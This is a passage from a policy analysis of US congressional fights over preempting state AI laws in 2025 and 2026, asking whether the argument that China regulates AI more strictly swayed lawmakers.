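At least one other opponent of the moratorium used the reply. *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off at the Knees*, an essay on the New York State Senate's website, said in a parenthesis that China had "far more national regulation around AI" and had caught up anyway. It mainly argued that American and Chinese companies would keep matching each other's advances, and that trillion-dollar companies could easily absorb the cost of regulation. The claim about cost may be true of Google, but it doesn't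 address Joyce's worry about small companies.

### The 99 to 1 vote

The House passed the tax bill in May with the moratorium in it. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the bill and was surprised to learn afterward that it included the moratorium. She called the provision a violation of states' rights and said she would have voted no had she known about it, according to The Dispatch's *GOP Lawmakers Wage Tug-of-War Over AI Regulation*.

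In the Senate, Cruz became the moratorium's main supporter. The Senate version pressured states by linking the moratorium to federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had campaigned against the provision, then agreed with Cruz on a compromise that would have shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted some laws, including child safety laws.

Late on 30 June Blackburn abandoned her compromise. News From The States reported that she called the language "unacceptable" because it did less than the proposed Kids Online Safety Act to let states protect children. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep it.

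The result makes the opposition look more united than it was. Cruz must have voted to remove his own provision, and he said later that month that the moratorium would "absolutely" come back. Once the compromise had collapsed, other supporters probably also saw no point in voting for a provision that was going to fail.

The count before the collapse is better evidence of what decided the matter. News From The States expected three Republicans besides Blackburn to vote against the moratorium: Hawley, Jerry Moran of Kansas and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin. If all 47 members of the Democratic caucus joined them, the opponents had 50 votes, which wasn't enough because an amendment fails on a tie. Blackburn's vote would have made 51. Other Republicans may have been wavering too, so she wasn't necessarily decisive. But if any one senator's reasons mattered, hers did, and she cited child safety.

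Other opponents talked mostly about the states and the people state laws protect:

- Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, spoke against the provision on the Senate floor on 3 June. The Congressional Record (2025) has him saying that states that see harms "must have the right to be able to legislate".
- California Democrats in the House wrote to Senate leaders two days later, in a letter that Representative Matsui's office (2025) published. They objected to a ban on states and local governments enforcing "their own" AI laws.
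- Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, held a press conference with Blackburn and the attorneys general of Washington and Tennessee. The transcript, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Virtual Press Conference on an AI Law Moratorium* (2025), opens with her complaint that the bill could stop reasonable laws against theft and fraud.
- Seventeen Republican governors asked congressional leaders to drop the provision, and so did forty state attorneys general from both parties.
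- Hawley's main worry was jobs. He asked The Dispatch whether America would still have any accountants, lawyers or truck drivers.

After the vote, Cantwell said that the Senate had refused to "run over good state consumer protection laws", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposed the moratorium, credited the result to a coalition that included 260 state lawmakers, more than 130 advocacy groups and child safety experts.

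Many opponents wanted states to keep their powers so that they could protect children, which makes the federalism and child safety arguments hard to separate. Together, they account for most of what opponents said in public. Murphy had published the reply that month, but there is no sign that it influenced the senators whose votes were in doubt.

The objection based on the race with China was on the losing side. AP described a Republican split between people wary of Big Tech's power and people who wanted a single national approach in order to compete with China. Whatever they believed about Chinese law, Republicans in the first group could agree that China was a dangerous competitor and still think it wrong to stop Tennessee from protecting its children and musicians.

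### Tillis and the provinces

Shortly after the vote, Tillis told The Dispatch why he had wanted to keep the moratorium. He said a patchwork of state rules would be a huge mistake because "in China, they're not doing this on a province level", and that the Communist Party would put its foot on the accelerator while America was putting "a little bit of water in our gas tank". Daniel Castro, of a Washington think tank that supported the moratorium, similarly told StateScoop that countries like China were "pursuing coordinated national strategies".

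The reply doesn't answer Tillis's objection, which was to the number of different sets of rules. A company might well spend less complying with one strict set than with fifty mild ones that contradict each other. Murphy's argument might even have strengthened his objection, since the regulations Murphy praised were national.

Tillis was roughly right about China, where the main AI rules are national even though local officials handle much of the everyday work. But his comparison of China's one set of rules with dozens of American state laws is a better argument for a federal AI law than for the moratorium. The moratorium offered no federal rules to replace the state ones, so it would have left American companies with almost no rules written for AI. The New York essay also called it a "false choice" to compare a patchwork of state laws with a coherent federal law that didn't exist.

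The essay also criticized supporters of the moratorium for not trying to estimate what state regulation cost. That is a fair criticism of the patchwork argument, but it also applies to the reply, because nobody has published a good estimate of what China's rules cost Chinese developers.

### The defence bill and the December order

Republican leaders tried again that autumn. In November 2025 Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said they were looking to add a ban on enforcing state AI laws to the annual defence bill, StateScoop reported. Trump publicly supported the idea, as did a coalition of technology companies backed by the White House's AI chief.

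The attempt to put the ban in the defence bill fared no better. Jack Reed of Rhode Island, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, dismissed the ban as a giveaway to Big Tech, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI regulation ban eludes White House despite defense bill push*. Several Republican lawmakers and governors also strongly opposed it. On 2 December Scalise conceded that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for the measure but said Republicans were still looking at other places, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

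Later that month, Trump acted without Congress by signing an executive order directing the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed federal agencies to identify "burdensome" state rules and withhold money, such as rural broadband funding, from states that kept them. This description comes from *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy*, a statement by opponents published by State Senator Mike Moore's office, in which they called the order "constitutionally questionable". Markey introduced a bill to stop the administration from carrying out the order.

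A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, and California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 as planned. But if the task force persuaded courts to strike down SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, neither China nor the United States would have binding rules aimed at the most dangerous abilities of AI models.

In March 2026 Trump sent Congress a roadmap for a federal law that would override state AI laws and keep some safeguards (Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Playbook Tests Congress' Appetite for Bipartisan Action* (2026)). The roadmap came closer to what Tillis had asked for. In June Obernolte and Trahan produced a draft that would override state laws for three years, rather than the ten that Trahan had opposed in 2025. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption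 of state laws* (2026).

### The order on voluntary testing

The race objection had its clearest effect in the White House. In May 2026, Trump called off his order on AI and cybersecurity because of China, and two weeks later he signed one with a shorter testing period.

This case is useful because the burden was small: companies could decline the tests. If worry about China could delay even voluntary testing, people who raise the objection don't always weigh how much a rule would burden companies.

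The reply works best against an objection like Trump's, because China's review is longer and compulsory. Sheehan made this case well, but only after Trump had signed the order, so his article can't be why Trump changed his mind. The shorter testing period suggests that the worry about delay remained.

### Autumn 2026

By September 2026 Congress was under much more pressure to act. A researcher who resigned from Anthropic had warned that people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by 2030 (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). Some lawmakers thought Dario Amodei's call to slow down didn't go far enough and wanted liability laws or a ban on superintelligence (Common Dreams, 2026, *'Hit the Brakes'*).

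House Speaker Mike Johnson answered with the race objection. Companies could regulate themselves, he said on 15 September, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). "If they want to slow it down, they should." But he rejected a moratorium on AI development because of China. (He meant a pause in building AI, whereas the moratorium of 2025 was a ban on enforcing state laws.)

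These two statements don't fit together well. If slowing down would give China the lead, it would do so whether companies chose to slow down or the government made them. Johnson may have expected that companies wouldn't slow down much on their own. He was also arguing against stopping AI development, which none of the main bills in Congress would have done.

John Thune, the Senate majority leader and also a Republican, took a different view on the same day. He told reporters that Congress could put guardrails around the most serious threats "without in any way harming our ability to stay ahead", according to Deseret News' *Companies warn AI needs to be reined in* (2026). This answers the race objection without claiming that China regulates AI more strictly. It resembles Toner's second argument, that regulation needn't slow innovation, which doesn't depend on whether China has any AI rules.

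Thune was working on a bill with Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Gold's sources thought it was the only AI safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027, but the senators hadn't published it by mid-September. Four other proposals were further along, at least formally. The last column of the table gives the closest equivalent to each that Chinese law already requires or allows.

| Sponsors | What the bill would do | Nearest binding Chinese rule |
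|---|---|---|
| Obernolte and Trahan (House) | Make large developers publish frameworks covering catastrophic risk; override state laws on AI development for three years | None |
| Hawley and Blumenthal (Senate) | Set up an Energy Department programme to test advanced AI, including for loss of control | None |
| Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran (House) | Require a "kill switch" in powerful models; let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns | The CAC can suspend a public service |
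| Warner (Senate) | Create a board to set safety standards, with access to new models at least 45 days before release | Generative AI filing, with tests mainly of content |

The reply suits these bills less well than it suited Toner's proposals or a labelling law, because the bills address frontier risk, on which China has guidance but hardly any binding rules. It would have been wrong to defend the Hawley-Blumenthal bill by saying that China already did the same. Hawley himself defended it by saying that the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and that he wanted "a little more process around it".

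Warner's bill is the partial exception. Its 45-day period would come before release rather than before training, and a supporter could fairly have said that Chinese companies already faced a compulsory wait of about that length, though the tests there covered different things.

On 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any senator can block. Cruz objected. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), he said that the bill gave too much power to the board and the Commerce Department, that federal standards also had to address the patchwork of state laws, and that America was in an economic and ideological race with China.

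In Roll Call's account of the debate, the bill's supporters didn't cite Chinese law in answering him. Warner said every senator he had talked to wanted to act. Brian Schatz of Hawaii asked whether companies heading for the biggest stock market flotations in history would regulate themselves at the expense of profit. Andy Kim of New Jersey pointed to safety incidents that companies had recently disclosed. Warner had cited China's head start in 2023, so he knew about its rules, but he may have thought the incidents were more persuasive.

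Johnson, Amodei and other technology executives were at the White House that day. Trump and the executives signed a joint commitment in which each company took responsibility for developing its technology safely. The commitment allowed that it might make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". Asked why the executives should be trusted to regulate themselves, Trump said, "Because they're outstanding people."

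The House had already recessed until after the midterm elections (McDaniel, *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI*, 2026). Eleven AI bills had come out of committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

The Democrats won the midterms in November, which should help them bring AI bills to a vote, but they disagree about overriding state laws. Trahan accepts doing so, while Cantwell opposes it if the federal standard is weak. Trump could also veto a bill. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), published in the conservative magazine National Review on 1 December, said that Amodei's latest request for federal rules had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

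### Signs of influence

The best evidence that the reply had influenced Congress would be a member who opposed a rule because of China, learned that China had stricter rules, and changed position for that reason. Toner and Murphy don't count, because they made the argument themselves. Hawley doesn't count either, because he had backed licensing before he asked Toner his question.

In September 2026, about fourteen months after he cast the only vote to keep the moratorium on state AI laws, Tillis rejected Trump's description of AI fears as a "hoax". He suggested that companies should design their own rules and some form of certification, and that Congress could write some of the rules into law. His emphasis had changed, but the change followed months of alarming news about AI, and he didn't mention Chinese regulation when he explained it to Roll Call.

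Thune's position hadn't changed much. He and Klobuchar had already moved an AI bill through committee in the previous Congress, so he seems to have believed for some time that America could regulate AI and stay ahead.

The argument may have had influence in private that the public record doesn't show. Congressional staff read Foreign Affairs and Carnegie articles, and a senator who has heard that China tests chatbots before release may worry less about voting for tests, without saying so in a speech. Politicians also have a reason not to say it, since few American senators would want to hold up the Chinese Communist Party as a model, especially when its most important AI regulation is largely about censorship.

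The argument that China regulates AI more strictly played little part in defeating the two attempts in Congress in 2025 to block state AI laws. Opponents won by talking about children, fraud and the rights of states. Their case was closer to Sunstein's response to the objection that regulation would hurt the United States in its AI race with China. He says a rule can be worth having for its effects at home, whatever China does.
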